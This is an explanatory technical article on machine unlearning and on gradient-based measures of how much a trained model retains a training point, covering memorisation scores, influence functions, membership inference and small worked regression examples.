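# Gradient-based measures of how much a trained model still retains a training point, and their use as unlearning scores

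## What does it mean for a trained model to retain a training point?

Machine unlearning removes the influence of chosen training data from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Cao and Yang coined the term in 2015, and privacy motivated most of the early work, because people who gave a company their data may later want it deleted. *Descent-to-Delete* (Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2020) points out that deleting a record from a database may keep it out of future models but does not affect models already trained on it.

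After unlearning a training point, researchers have to check that it worked. The sure way is to train new models without the data and compare. This takes a lot of compute, so researchers have proposed scores that take less, many of them computed from the gradients used in training. But a small gradient on a training point has at least three possible explanations. The model may have forgotten the point, it may have memorised it, or it may have learned enough from similar data to fit the point without training on it.

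### Parameters, loss and gradients

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights and written together as $\theta$. For an input $x$ with correct label $y$, the loss $\ell$ increases as the model's answer gets worse. Classifiers mostly use the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. This loss is about 0.01 when the probability is 0.99 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01.

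The gradient of the loss is the list of its derivatives with respect to every parameter, so it is as long as $\theta$ itself. Each entry is the rate at which the loss would change if that one parameter moved slightly. Training repeatedly draws a small random batch $B$ of examples and shifts the parameters against their gradients. Write $g_z$ for the gradient of the loss on example $z$ at the present parameters. As Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, set it out, one step is then

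$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \sum_{z\in B} g_z,$$

where $\eta$, the learning rate, is a small constant. A training point therefore acts on the model through its own gradient, the per-example gradient, at the steps where it happens to be in the batch, and through whatever those nudges do to all the later steps.

The gradient norm is a single number, the length of the gradient vector, computed as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and it describes curvature, meaning how fast the gradient changes as the parameters change. It has a row and a column for every parameter, so a model with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries.

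### Retention as a comparison with models that never had the point

Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues set a typical unlearning problem as a competition in 2023 and describe it in *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024). A model is trained to predict people's ages from photographs of their faces, and some of those people then ask for their data to be deleted. Their photographs are the forget set, and the rest of the training data is the retain set. A retrained model is one trained from scratch on the retain set alone. It is the standard for success because the deleted photographs had no part in its training.

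Retention is how much a trained model still differs from the model it would have been without training on a given point. Because this is a counterfactual comparison, retention cannot be determined from the trained model alone, just as one cannot tell what a medicine did from a patient's present health alone.

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gave the comparison its standard form for classifiers. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the dataset and $(x_i, y_i)$ one example in it. Write $p_{\text{with}}(i)$ for the probability that a model trained on all of $\mathcal{D}$ gives $x_i$ the label $y_i$, and $p_{\text{without}}(i)$ for the same probability when the model trains on everything except that example. Both probabilities are over the randomness of training. The memorisation score is the difference:

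$$\mathrm{mem}(i) = p_{\text{with}}(i) - p_{\text{without}}(i).$$ Take a photograph of a cat that somebody has labelled "chair". Suppose 98 per cent of models trained with it answer "chair" and 1 per cent of models trained without it do. The score is 0.97. An ordinary photograph of a cat, labelled "cat", might get its label from 99 per cent of models trained with it and 98 per cent of models trained without it, for a score of 0.01. Feldman counts a label as memorised when the score passes some fixed constant such as 0.5.

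High memorization scores are common. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, estimated that about 32 per cent of the examples in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, scored 0.3 or more. Some of these were mislabelled and others were merely unusual. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 per cent, compared with 2.6 per cent for a random set of the same size. So a good part of what a model retains about single points improves its test accuracy.

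*Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) adapts the measure to text by replacing the probability of the right label with the share of a document's tokens (roughly, words) that the model predicts correctly. Templated stock-market notices with many near-copies in the data scored about 0.04, while an old news item in capital letters scored 0.65. The hardest documents, such as badly formatted text, also scored low, because even the models trained on them could not learn them. A low score can therefore mean either that every model predicts a training point well or that none does.

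Feldman's formula describes ordinary training, but it can also be used to check unlearning if the unlearned model replaces the model trained on all the data. The model trained without the point stays as the comparison. The difference can be negative, because a method that overcorrects leaves a model that does worse on the point than a retrained one would. This worse performance is also a trace of the point.

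### Why the comparison is between distributions

The same training code run on the same data gives a different model each time, because the parameters start at random values and the examples arrive in random order. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid et al., 2025) therefore treats the final weights as one draw from a probability distribution that depends on the dataset. The difference between one model trained with a point and one trained without it reflects both the effect of the point and the randomness of the two runs. According to *TRAP* (2026), a paper on privacy in language models, such a pair, trained the same way on random halves of the data, gives an estimate that is right on average but noisy.

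Averages can miss something too. In a small regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a training example whose removal shifted the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary far more from run to run. The formal definition of unlearning therefore covers the whole distribution. An unlearning algorithm takes the trained model, the forget set and the data, and produces a new model. For any set $R$ of possible models, let $u(R)$ be the probability that this new model falls in $R$, and $r(R)$ the probability that a model retrained on the retain set does. The algorithm achieves $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-unlearning if, for every $R$,

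$$r(R) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,u(R)+\delta \qquad\text{and}\qquad u(R) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,r(R)+\delta.$$

Under this definition, unlearning produces models with any given property about as often as retraining does, to within a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$ plus a small allowance $\delta$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the factor is 1.105. When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, the two distributions are identical and the unlearning is exact. Neel and colleagues used this definition for long sequences of additions and deletions. Its form comes from differential privacy, which limits how much a published result can depend on any one person's data.

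The definition limits how reliably anyone can tell whether a model came from unlearning or from retraining. If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small, no method of guessing can have a low error rate on both unlearned and retrained models. If $\delta$ is zero and some method is wrong on only 5 per cent of each, $\varepsilon$ must be at least $\log(0.95/0.05)$, or about 2.9. The competition organisers estimated $\varepsilon$ in a similar way, by comparing how confident many unlearned and many retrained models were in the right answer for each forgotten photograph.

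*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) uses a stricter test, in which the guesser also knows the starting weights and the order of the data. The lower bounds on $\varepsilon$ were very small for methods with a mathematical guarantee, but frequently exceeded 50 for popular methods without one, such as fine-tuning on the retain set or raising the loss on the forget set. A guarantee with $\varepsilon$ that large would be meaningless, since $e^{50}$ is about $5\times10^{21}$.

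One may object that a person who asks for deletion cares about the model in use, not an average over models that nobody will train. *MAGIC* (2025), a paper on tracing model behaviour to data, addresses this by fixing all the randomness in training, so only the data can change the model. A training point then has a definite effect on that particular model, though the effect is still counterfactual and holds only for a single random seed.

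### Four things that scores mix up

A model's ability to predict a training point does not show that it retains that point. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues took passages that a language model could complete word for word, deleted them from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40 per cent of them. Some had near-duplicates left in the data, and others followed a pattern, such as counting, that any competent model could continue. When the filter also removed approximate matches, the figure fell to about 1 per cent. How much of a point a model retains therefore depends on whether near-copies count as part of the point.

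Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, reached a similar result without retraining. They tested whether a passage's ending was likely only after its own beginning or also after many unrelated beginnings. In the largest models they tried, 55 to 90 per cent of the sequences labelled as memorised under earlier criteria had endings that were also likely after unrelated beginnings. This range is a rough estimate, because their test only approximates the counterfactual, with a correlation of 0.71 across 50 passages.

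Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) argue in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* that researchers have been using "unlearning" for two different goals. Untraining removes the effect of having trained on the particular examples in the forget set, and its reference is a model trained on the retain set. Unlearning, in their stricter sense, removes the whole concept or behaviour those examples represent, so its reference is a model that never saw any example of it, including examples outside the forget set.

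A dataset of shapes illustrates the difference between untraining and unlearning. The forget set holds two circles and a star, and the retain set still has several circles but fewer stars. A perfectly untrained model still recognises the two circles but fails on the star. Unlearning "circle or star" should make the model fail on every circle and every star. If all the points in a forget set have very low memorisation scores, untraining them should leave the model unchanged, while unlearning their concept could require a large change. Deleting a user's data calls for untraining, while removing knowledge of how to make weapons calls for unlearning. The $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ definition describes untraining, although it is called unlearning, and retention also concerns untraining.

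A gradient directly measures how sensitive the loss on a point is to small changes in the present weights, rather than any of these. If the finished model gives each of the two cat photographs its assigned label with probability 0.98, the loss is the same on both, and both gradients may well be small. Yet the model gives one label only because it trained on that photograph, and would give the other regardless. Calculating a gradient involves no comparison with a model trained without the point, so any link between gradient and retention has to come from a further argument or from experiment.

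### Membership inference

Membership inference tries to tell from a trained model whether a given example was in its training data. The simplest attack guesses "yes" when the loss is low. On an image classifier, Carlini and colleagues found that this attack was right 60 per cent of the time overall, but only 48 per cent of the time on the 1 per cent of images with the lowest loss, where its guesses should have been most reliable. Many of those images were just easy to classify. Their own attack trains many models with the example and many without, then works out which group the target model's confidence fits better. The memorisation score relies on the same comparison. Researchers therefore use membership inference to test unlearning, because a model that no longer retains a point should look like one that never trained on it. The test suits untraining, but Triantafillou and colleagues note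 that a model can pass it on every forgotten example and still retain the concept.

Even strong membership inference attacks have had modest success on language models. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models to test such attacks. Under typical training conditions, their attack ranked a random member above a random non-member less than 70 per cent of the time, where chance is 50, and its classification of many individual examples could change with the random seed. Of the 1,000 examples it most confidently classified as members of one model's training data, 713 were members. The researchers could not get the model to reproduce any of the 713 with meaningful probability; the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts. A training point can therefore leave a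 detectable trace even when the model is very unlikely to reproduce it.

### The price of the direct answer

Estimating Feldman's score to within 0.1, one point at a time, takes millions of training runs for a dataset of 50,000 examples. Feldman and Zhang reduced the number of runs by training each model on a random 70 per cent of the data, so that every model serves as a "with" case for some points and a "without" case for the others. They still needed 2,000 models for ImageNet and 4,000 for a smaller image collection. When they retrained only the last layer of the network to save more computation, the estimate failed completely to detect memorised examples. Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small language models for each of their datasets.

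Retraining that many times defeats the purpose of unlearning, which is to avoid retraining even once. The 2023 competition allowed entrants roughly a fifth of the time needed for one retraining. The comparison is also often impossible, because people who work on large pretrained language models commonly have the final weights but no control over the training data and no record of which examples produced which behaviour.

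Given the weights and a training example, one forward and one backward pass through the network give the gradient for that example. Influence functions combine this gradient with the Hessian to estimate the effect of removing the point. The efficacy score uses only gradient norms on the forget set.

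## How do influence functions estimate the effect of removing a point?

An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one point were removed from its training set. The estimate comes from calculating how the best-fitting parameters shift when the point's weight in the training loss is reduced slightly, then extrapolating to a weight of zero.

### Deriving the formula

Let $R(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_i \ell(z_i,\theta)$ be the average loss over $n$ training points, and let $\hat\theta$ be the parameters that minimise it. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, assume that $R$ is smooth and strictly convex, which means bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. Now add a small extra weight $\epsilon$ to one training point $z$. The new minimum is

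$$\hat\theta_\epsilon=\arg\min_\theta\; R(\theta)+\epsilon\,\ell(z,\theta).$$

The gradient is zero at a minimum, so

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon)+\epsilon\,\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta_\epsilon)=0.$$

This equation holds for every small $\epsilon$, so its derivative with respect to $\epsilon$ is zero too. At $\epsilon=0$, the first term changes because the parameters move, and it contributes the Hessian $H$ times the rate of that movement. The second term contributes the point's own gradient, $g_z$. Therefore

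$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}+g_z=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}=-H^{-1}g_z.$$

Each point has weight $1/n$ in $R$, so removing $z$ means setting $\epsilon=-1/n$. If the parameters kept moving at the same rate all the way, the total change would be

$$\hat\theta_{-z}-\hat\theta\approx\frac1n H^{-1}g_z.$$

The inverse Hessian accounts for the rest of the data. Removing $z$ moves the parameters little in directions where the average loss curves steeply, because the other points hold them in place. The same gradient moves them much further in directions where the loss is nearly flat. When Koh and Liang left out this factor for a simple classifier of handwritten ones and sevens, every training image with the test image's label appeared to help the prediction, although many actually harmed it.

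To estimate the effect on the loss at some example $t$, multiply the parameter change by the gradient at $t$:

$$\ell(t,\hat\theta_{-z})-\ell(t,\hat\theta)\approx\frac1n\,g_t^{\top}H^{-1}g_z.$$

Self-influence is the case where $t$ is the training point itself, which gives $\frac1n\,g_z^{\top}H^{-1}g_z$. It estimates how much higher the loss on $z$ would be if the model had never trained on it. Feldman's memorisation score makes the same comparison with probabilities instead of losses, but needs many retrained models. Replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix turns self-influence into the squared gradient norm divided by $n$, so the gradient norm is a version of self-influence that leaves out curvature. Both are zero when the gradient is zero, whatever the reason.

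Koh and Liang used self-influence to find labelling errors. They flipped the labels of 10 per cent of the emails in a spam dataset and simulated a person checking the emails in order of self-influence. The simulated person needed to check fewer emails to find the flipped labels than when checking in order of loss.

Estimating the effect of removing a data point is a much older idea than deep learning. The jackknife, a statistical method from the 1950s, recomputes an estimate with each point left out in turn. Jaeckel's infinitesimal jackknife of 1972 changes the weight of each point by a tiny amount instead. Cook's distance, from 1977, measures how far the fitted values of a regression move when it loses one point. The datasets were small. For example, Koh and Liang cite a 1980 paper with 24 data points and 10 parameters.

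### A regression with three points

Fitting the one-parameter model $y=wx$ by least squares to the points (1,1), (2,2) and (3,6) gives a slope of $\sum xy/\sum x^2=23/14\approx1.643$. The first two points lie on $y=x$, so without the third point the slope is 1. The true effect of removing the third point is therefore a change of $-0.643$ in the slope.

For the influence estimate, let the loss be half the squared error. The fitted line predicts 4.929 at $x=3$, which is 1.071 too low, and the gradient is $-3\times1.071=-3.214$. The second derivative of the loss on each point is $x^2$, so the average over the three points is $14/3$. The estimated change in slope is

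$$\frac13\left(\frac{14}{3}\right)^{-1}(-3.214)=\frac{-3.214}{14}=-0.230,$$

which is little more than a third of the true change.

The estimate is too small because the third point also contributes much of the curvature. Its share, which statisticians call the point's leverage, is $9/14=0.643$. This matches the size of the true change here only by coincidence. Removing the point reduces the curvature from 14 to 5, so the slope changes more than an estimate based on the original Hessian predicts. Dividing the same gradient by 5 gives the exact answer, $-0.643$.

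This corrected calculation is a Newton step on the retain set's loss. It jumps to the lowest point of a quadratic curve with the same slope and curvature as that loss. A least-squares loss is quadratic, so one step reaches its minimum.

In a least-squares regression, the influence estimate for one point equals the true change multiplied by one minus the point's leverage. The point (1,1) has a leverage of 0.071, so the estimate for removing it, 0.046, is close to the true change of 0.049. Self-influence can be further off. For the third point, the predicted rise in loss is 0.738, but the actual rise is 3.926, from 0.574 to 4.5.

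The error can be even larger for a forget set of several points, because the influence estimate for a set is the sum of the estimates for its points. Suppose we remove both (2,2) and (3,6). Their separate estimates are $+0.184$ and $-0.230$, which sum to $-0.046$. The true change is again $-0.643$, fourteen times as large. A Newton step with the Hessian of the one remaining point gives this change exactly.

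Rubinstein and Hopkins (2026), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, worked out how these errors grow in larger convex problems. Earlier guarantees required the loss to curve upwards by some minimum amount everywhere. Theirs requires this only near the Newton step. For logistic regression with $d$ parameters and normally distributed inputs, removing $k$ random points out of $n$ leaves the Newton step with an average error that scales as $kd/n^2$. The average gap between the two estimates scales as

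$$\frac{(k+d)\sqrt{kd}}{n^2}.$$

Both expressions omit constants and logarithmic factors. They imply that, for a single point, the influence function's error is larger by a factor of about $\sqrt d$, which is 10 for a model with 100 parameters. The proof assumes that $k$ and $d$ are both far below $\sqrt n$, so it does not cover neural networks with more parameters than training examples.

Newton steps are rarely used at scale because each new forget set needs its own inverse Hessian, while influence functions use the same one for every point. Newton steps matter more for certified removal, which comes with a mathematical guarantee.

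### What goes wrong in deep networks

The number of operations needed to invert a Hessian grows with the cube of the number of parameters, reaching about $10^{18}$ for a million parameters. Koh and Liang avoided the inversion by solving $Hv=g$ for $v=H^{-1}g$. They used two methods, conjugate gradients and a random-sampling method now known as LiSSA. Both require only products of the Hessian with a vector, which each take about as much computation as a gradient. Their estimates closely matched the results of retraining for a logistic regression with 7,840 parameters. For a neural network with 2,616 parameters, the correlation between the estimates and the retraining results was 0.86.

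But the derivation does not strictly apply to the small network. A deep network's loss has many minima, so a model retrained from scratch may end up far from the original for reasons unrelated to the missing point. The loss may also be flat in some directions, in which case the Hessian is singular and $H^{-1}$ does not exist, or it may curve downwards.

The usual fix is damping, which adds a small constant $\lambda$ to the diagonal of the Hessian. In a direction with curvature 0.0001, the inverse Hessian multiplies the gradient by 10,000 without damping and by about 99 with $\lambda=0.01$. Damping makes the calculation possible by penalising movement away from the current parameters, but it also makes the size of the estimate depend on $\lambda$.

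Finally, the derivation assumes that the gradient of the average loss is zero, but it usually isn't, because people stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. Some of the difference between the original model and one trained without the point comes from training for longer rather than from removing the point.

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) measured how much these problems matter. They first used a network small enough that they could compute its Hessian exactly. The rank correlation between the estimated and actual effects of removing training points was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.508 without it. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it.

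The results on larger networks varied. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, results for some networks were better without weight decay. On ImageNet, correlations for two test images were below 0.15, but the reference was unreliable. Two more passes through the training set changed the loss on one of those images by 0.679, which could easily obscure the effect of removing one photograph from 1.2 million. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) re-examined these experiments, and part of the apparent fragility seems to have come from the design of the evaluation.

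### What the estimate approximates instead

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) split the disagreement between influence estimates and retraining into five parts. Three arise because the two methods target different quantities: influence functions start from the trained parameters rather than from scratch, they use damping, and the model's training is unfinished. The other two are calculation errors, from treating the response to removal as linear and from solving $Hv=g$ only approximately. The first three accounted for most of the disagreement in every neural network they tested.

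They then defined a quantity without those three differences, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). To compute it, they start from the trained model and adjust its parameters to raise the loss on the chosen point, while penalizing changes in the predictions on the training set and large changes in the parameters. For networks trained on handwritten digits, the table gives the correlation between influence estimates and each of three references.

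| Network | Retraining from scratch | Training on from the present parameters | PBRF |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Each network had only 20 training points removed, one at a time, so the smaller correlations could be due to chance. Some rank correlations with the PBRF were also lower, down to 0.52 for LeNet. Still, the last column differs clearly from the other two.

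Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate the PBRF, which is good enough for finding mislabelled examples. This is less reassuring for unlearning, because retention is defined by comparison with models that never trained on the point, whereas the PBRF describes a small adjustment to a model that did. The point could have affected early training in a way that no small adjustment at the end would reveal.

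There is now also an argument that influence functions can say something about training without assuming convexity. Mlodozeniec and colleagues compared them with unrolled differentiation, which follows the effect of a point's weight through every training step. Let $r_t$ be the accumulated effect on the parameters at step $t$ of removing the point $z$. With a batch of $B$ examples and learning rate $\eta$, it changes as

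$$r_{t+1}=(I-\eta H_t)\,r_t+\frac{\eta}{B}\,g_z\,[z\text{ is in the batch}],$$

where $H_t$ is the Hessian for that batch and the bracket is 1 or 0. Curvature makes old effects fade, and each appearance of the point adds a new one. If training settles where the Hessian and gradient are roughly constant, the two balance on average at $r=\frac1nH^{-1}g_z$, which is the influence formula.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that, under some assumptions, influence functions approximate unrolled differentiation after long enough training. Unrolled differentiation tends to be more accurate in experiments, but it uses the whole training trajectory and takes more computation.

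### Further training as the reference

Someone who downloads a finished model usually cannot rerun its training. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, argue that the sensible goal in this case is to measure how sensitive the finished model is to a point, since the point's contribution to the original training cannot be recovered. As their reference measurement, they train one copy of the model further on all the data and another without the point, then average the difference between the two copies' outputs over many random orderings of the data. Subtracting the first copy's output removes the effect of training for longer.

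Several gradient-based scores approximate the effect of removing a training point $z$. A linear approximation of the loss gives a score proportional to $g_t^{\top}g_z$, the dot product of two gradients. Including curvature gives the influence function. When the model has not finished training, an exact treatment adds a term to $g_z$, equal to the Hessian of the loss on $z$ times the parameter change expected from further training on all the data. Existing methods leave this term out.

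Wei and colleagues then tested eight methods on tables of numbers, photographs and short texts, averaging over 100 random orderings. The dot product agreed best with further training at the start, sometimes very closely, but less closely as training continued. Influence functions computed with conjugate gradients or LiSSA agreed about equally well throughout, and sometimes improved, but never matched the dot product's best. DataInf, an influence method that needs less computation, gave nearly the same scores as the dot product. All the methods did much worse on photographs and text than on tables.

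Adding curvature did not improve the scores overall, at least for the amounts of further training tested. The ranking of methods depends on how much further training is used, and the right amount is still unsettled.

Further training is also a weaker reference than retraining for checking deletion. Continuing to train without a point is the same as fine-tuning on the retain set, and Sarmasarkar and colleagues found that this often leaves a model easy to distinguish from a retrained one. Leaving a point out of the next few epochs may change little even if the point has already had a large effect on the model.

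### Estimators for large models

For language models, even storing the gradients is difficult. *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* (2026) estimates that storing them for 10,000 examples would take roughly 140 terabytes for a model with 7 billion parameters. Its method, RISE, instead stores compressed information from the model's final output layer.

The Hessian needs a series of approximations, which Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, tested one at a time:

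- The generalised Gauss–Newton matrix keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the network's outputs and drops the curvature of the network itself. With the usual losses, this rules out downward curvature.
- A block-diagonal version ignores interactions between layers, so each layer has its own smaller matrix to invert.
- K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) builds each layer's matrix from two much smaller ones, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block has a million rows, but each factor has only about 1,000. The price is an assumption that the inputs and gradients are independent.
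- EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's directions and corrects the amount of curvature along each of them.

In small networks trained on 1,617 images of digits, better approximations of the Hessian consistently gave better influence scores. This result was not guaranteed, because a more accurate Hessian could have brought the scores closer to a quantity of no interest. Most of the loss in quality came from K-FAC's errors in the amount of curvature, which EK-FAC is meant to correct. EK-FAC has also made influence functions feasible for very large models. *A Dual Representation of Influence Functions for Linearizable Models* (2026) reports that researchers have used it on language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

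Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, used retraining to test whether the scores find the right data in language models. They removed every training sentence they could find with a certain grammatical construction, or about a certain fact, and trained a second model on the rest. They kept only the test questions that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, because the removed sentences had plainly made a difference there. Then they checked how many of the ten highest-scoring training sentences came from the removed set.

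For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86 per cent did. The best figure was 30 per cent for reflexive pronouns such as "himself", which an ordinary keyword search found every time, and 35 per cent for facts. Many of the other high-scoring sentences were indirectly relevant. For facts learned from Wikipedia, 66 per cent of the top ten mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects. K-FAC was the most consistent method, and gradient similarity without curvature was the weakest.

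That last result seems to conflict with Wei and colleagues' tests, in which dot products performed well. But those tests compared scores with the effect of a little further training, while Sindlinger and colleagues removed whole groups of sentences and retrained from scratch. Curvature may matter more for the second task. Sindlinger and colleagues also used small models with one random seed each, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

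Removing the sentences about a fact often made no difference. Among facts with enough support in the data, accuracy fell by only 3 to 4 percentage points, from 18.8 per cent in one model and 20.5 per cent in the other. For most of the facts that the full models got right, the filtered models could still pick the right answer because they had learned it from other text. A low retention score would be correct in such cases, even though the model still has the fact.

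These tests also provide little evidence about gradient norms, which measure only a gradient's length. Sindlinger and colleagues divide each gradient by its length so that a few very large ones do not dominate, and *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which traces grammatical knowledge in language models, does the same. Their scores therefore depend on the directions of the gradients.

### Using influence to delete data

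If influence functions estimate what removing a point would do to the parameters, one might try to delete a forget set by making that change. Wu, Kambimbi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?*, tested an indirect way of doing so. Let $\rho$ be the forget set's share of the data, $H_R$ the Hessian of the retain-set loss and $g_F$ the average gradient on the forget set. Near a minimum, retraining should shift the parameters by about

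$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\,H_R^{-1}g_F.$$

This is the Newton step for a group of points. Deep Perturbation Learning, the method tested, makes small changes to training images instead of applying this step directly to the parameters. It chooses the changes so that a short round of training on the images should push the parameters in roughly the same direction.

The public code had two faults. It calculated the image changes on randomly cropped and flipped copies but applied them to the originals, and its label changes were too small for the number format to register. After the image changes were corrected, the method was tested on CIFAR-10, with 5,000 of the 50,000 training images as the forget set and a retrained model for comparison.

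The method failed a preset test of direct deletion with all three random seeds. In the detailed run, the best version still classified every image it was meant to forget correctly, while the retrained model got 94.58 per cent right. Its average difference from the retrained model, over several measures of accuracy and membership inference, was 4.37, compared with 1.75 for SalUn, which changes only the weights most sensitive to the forget set. Compared with the same training on unaltered images, the perturbations made the method's average difference slightly larger for two seeds and 0.011 smaller for the third, where accuracy on the retain and test sets also fell. The perturbations also did not reliably help to preserve accuracy or speed up another unlearning method.

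This is good evidence against that particular method for deleting random images, but much weaker evidence against influence functions, because the calculation did not come close to solving $Hv=g$, as an influence function requires. After 20 rounds of conjugate gradients, the remaining error was 98.5 per cent of the error at $v=0$. After 80 rounds it was still 98 per cent, yet the resulting image changes had a cosine similarity of only 0.219 to those from 20 rounds. An accurate solution might have behaved differently.

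Even with an accurate solver, Wu and colleagues' experiment would not have tested influence as a score, because they did not calculate self-influence for individual images or compare it with how much each image's removal changed a retrained model. A score could rank images correctly even if no small change to the pixels could produce the right change in the parameters. The results do show that a solver can run to its usual limit and return a vector far from $H^{-1}g$, so an influence score from a deep network means little unless the solver's remaining error is reported with it.

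## Does a small gradient mean that a point is forgotten or memorised?

Even with a perfect solver, influence scores have the problem that the estimate is zero whenever the point's own gradient is zero. Researchers have interpreted a small gradient both as a sign that the model has forgotten the point and as a sign that it has memorised it.

One interpretation is that a small gradient indicates low retention, because a point with a small gradient changes the weights much less during training than a point with a large one. Self-influence at the end of training leads to the same interpretation, since a small gradient tends to make self-influence low.

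On the opposite reading, a small gradient is a sign that the model trained on the point. As training reduces the loss on its examples, their gradients shrink because there is less left to correct. Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018), in *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*, tracked the gradient norm of a network's last layer while the network trained on shopping records. The norm fell for records in the training set but not for other records.

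Both readings can be true of the same point. It may have changed the weights a lot early in training and have a small gradient at the end because those changes made the model fit it. The gradient at the final weights doesn't show that earlier effect, which is one reason to add up gradients over the whole of training instead. The conflict is clearest in a membership test by Cohen and Giryes, described by Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues (2025) in *ImpMIA*. The test treats self-influence close to zero, on a correctly classified example, as a sign that the model trained on it, whereas Koh and Liang treated high self-influence as a sign that a point mattered to the model.

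### The GradNorm test

GradNorm is the simplest membership test of this kind. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Pandora's White-Box*, introduced it for language models. It classifies a text $x$ as a member of the training data if

$$\|\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta,x)\|_p<\tau,$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold and $p$ sets how to measure length: $p=2$ gives the usual length, $p=1$ the sum of the absolute entries and $p=\infty$ the largest absolute entry. The smaller the norm, the stronger the evidence of membership.

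The argument for the test is that training brings the model near a minimum of the average training loss, where the average gradient is about zero. Wang and colleagues rightly call this only a loose motivation, because an average of zero does not require each gradient to be zero. In the earlier regression with three points, the gradients are 0.643, 2.571 and −3.214, which sum to zero. GradNorm would rate the third point the least likely member, even though removing it changes the slope most. It would also classify any new point on the fitted line as a member. Only a model flexible enough to fit every training point exactly has a zero gradient on each one.

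Wang and colleagues tried the test on Pythia, a family of language models with public training data. The only version that worked at all used the largest entry of the gradient with respect to the input embedding (the vectors that encode the text), rather than the gradient with respect to the weights. Across seven model sizes, it ranked a random member above a random non-member between 48 and 65 per cent of the time. When the threshold was set to wrongly flag 1 per cent of non-members, it found fewer than 1 per cent of members at every size, which is worse than random guessing.

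Image classifiers fit their training data more closely, and gradient norms distinguish members from non-members better there. In Golbari and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, a score built from the norms in each layer ranked members above non-members 81 per cent of the time, as often as any method they tried. Most of the non-members came from a different image collection, which may have made the two groups easier to tell apart. But with a threshold that flagged 0.01 per cent of non-members, the score identified only 0.11 per cent of members, or about 28 of 25,000 images. Carlini and colleagues found the same weakness in the attack based on loss.

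### A zero gradient at three levels of retention

A model with two weights shows what the final gradient leaves out. Let the prediction for an input $x=(x_1,x_2)$ be $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, with half the squared error as the loss. The training inputs are (1,0) and (0,1), both with label 1. The weights $w=(1,1)$ fit both points exactly, so the loss gradient is zero at each.

If we remove the second point and retrain, the remaining point requires $w_1=1$ but puts no condition on $w_2$. Gradient descent from zero never changes $w_2$, because the gradient on (1,0) has no component in that direction, so training ends at $w=(1,0)$. This is the shortest weight vector that fits the data exactly (the smallest-norm fit). The prediction for the removed point falls from 1 to 0, so the original model had wholly memorised it.

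If the data had instead contained two copies of (0,1), the fit would still be (1,1) and every gradient would be zero, but removing one copy would change nothing. In an intermediate case, the second input is (0.8, 0.6), which resembles the first, and a model trained without it still predicts 0.8 for that input.

| Second training point | Prediction before removal | Prediction after retraining | Gradient norm before removal | Gradient norm after retraining |
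|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| (0,1), nothing similar in the data | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.8, 0.6), similar to the first point | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| (0,1), with an exact copy in the data | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The influence estimate and the Newton step are both zero in every row. Further training on the retain set would not move the weights either, because they already fit every remaining point. As Bae and colleagues describe, when many weight vectors fit the data equally well, gradient descent on a quadratic loss ends at the one nearest to its starting point. Retraining from scratch ends at (1,0), while a method that starts from the trained model stays at the trained weights because they are already a minimum.

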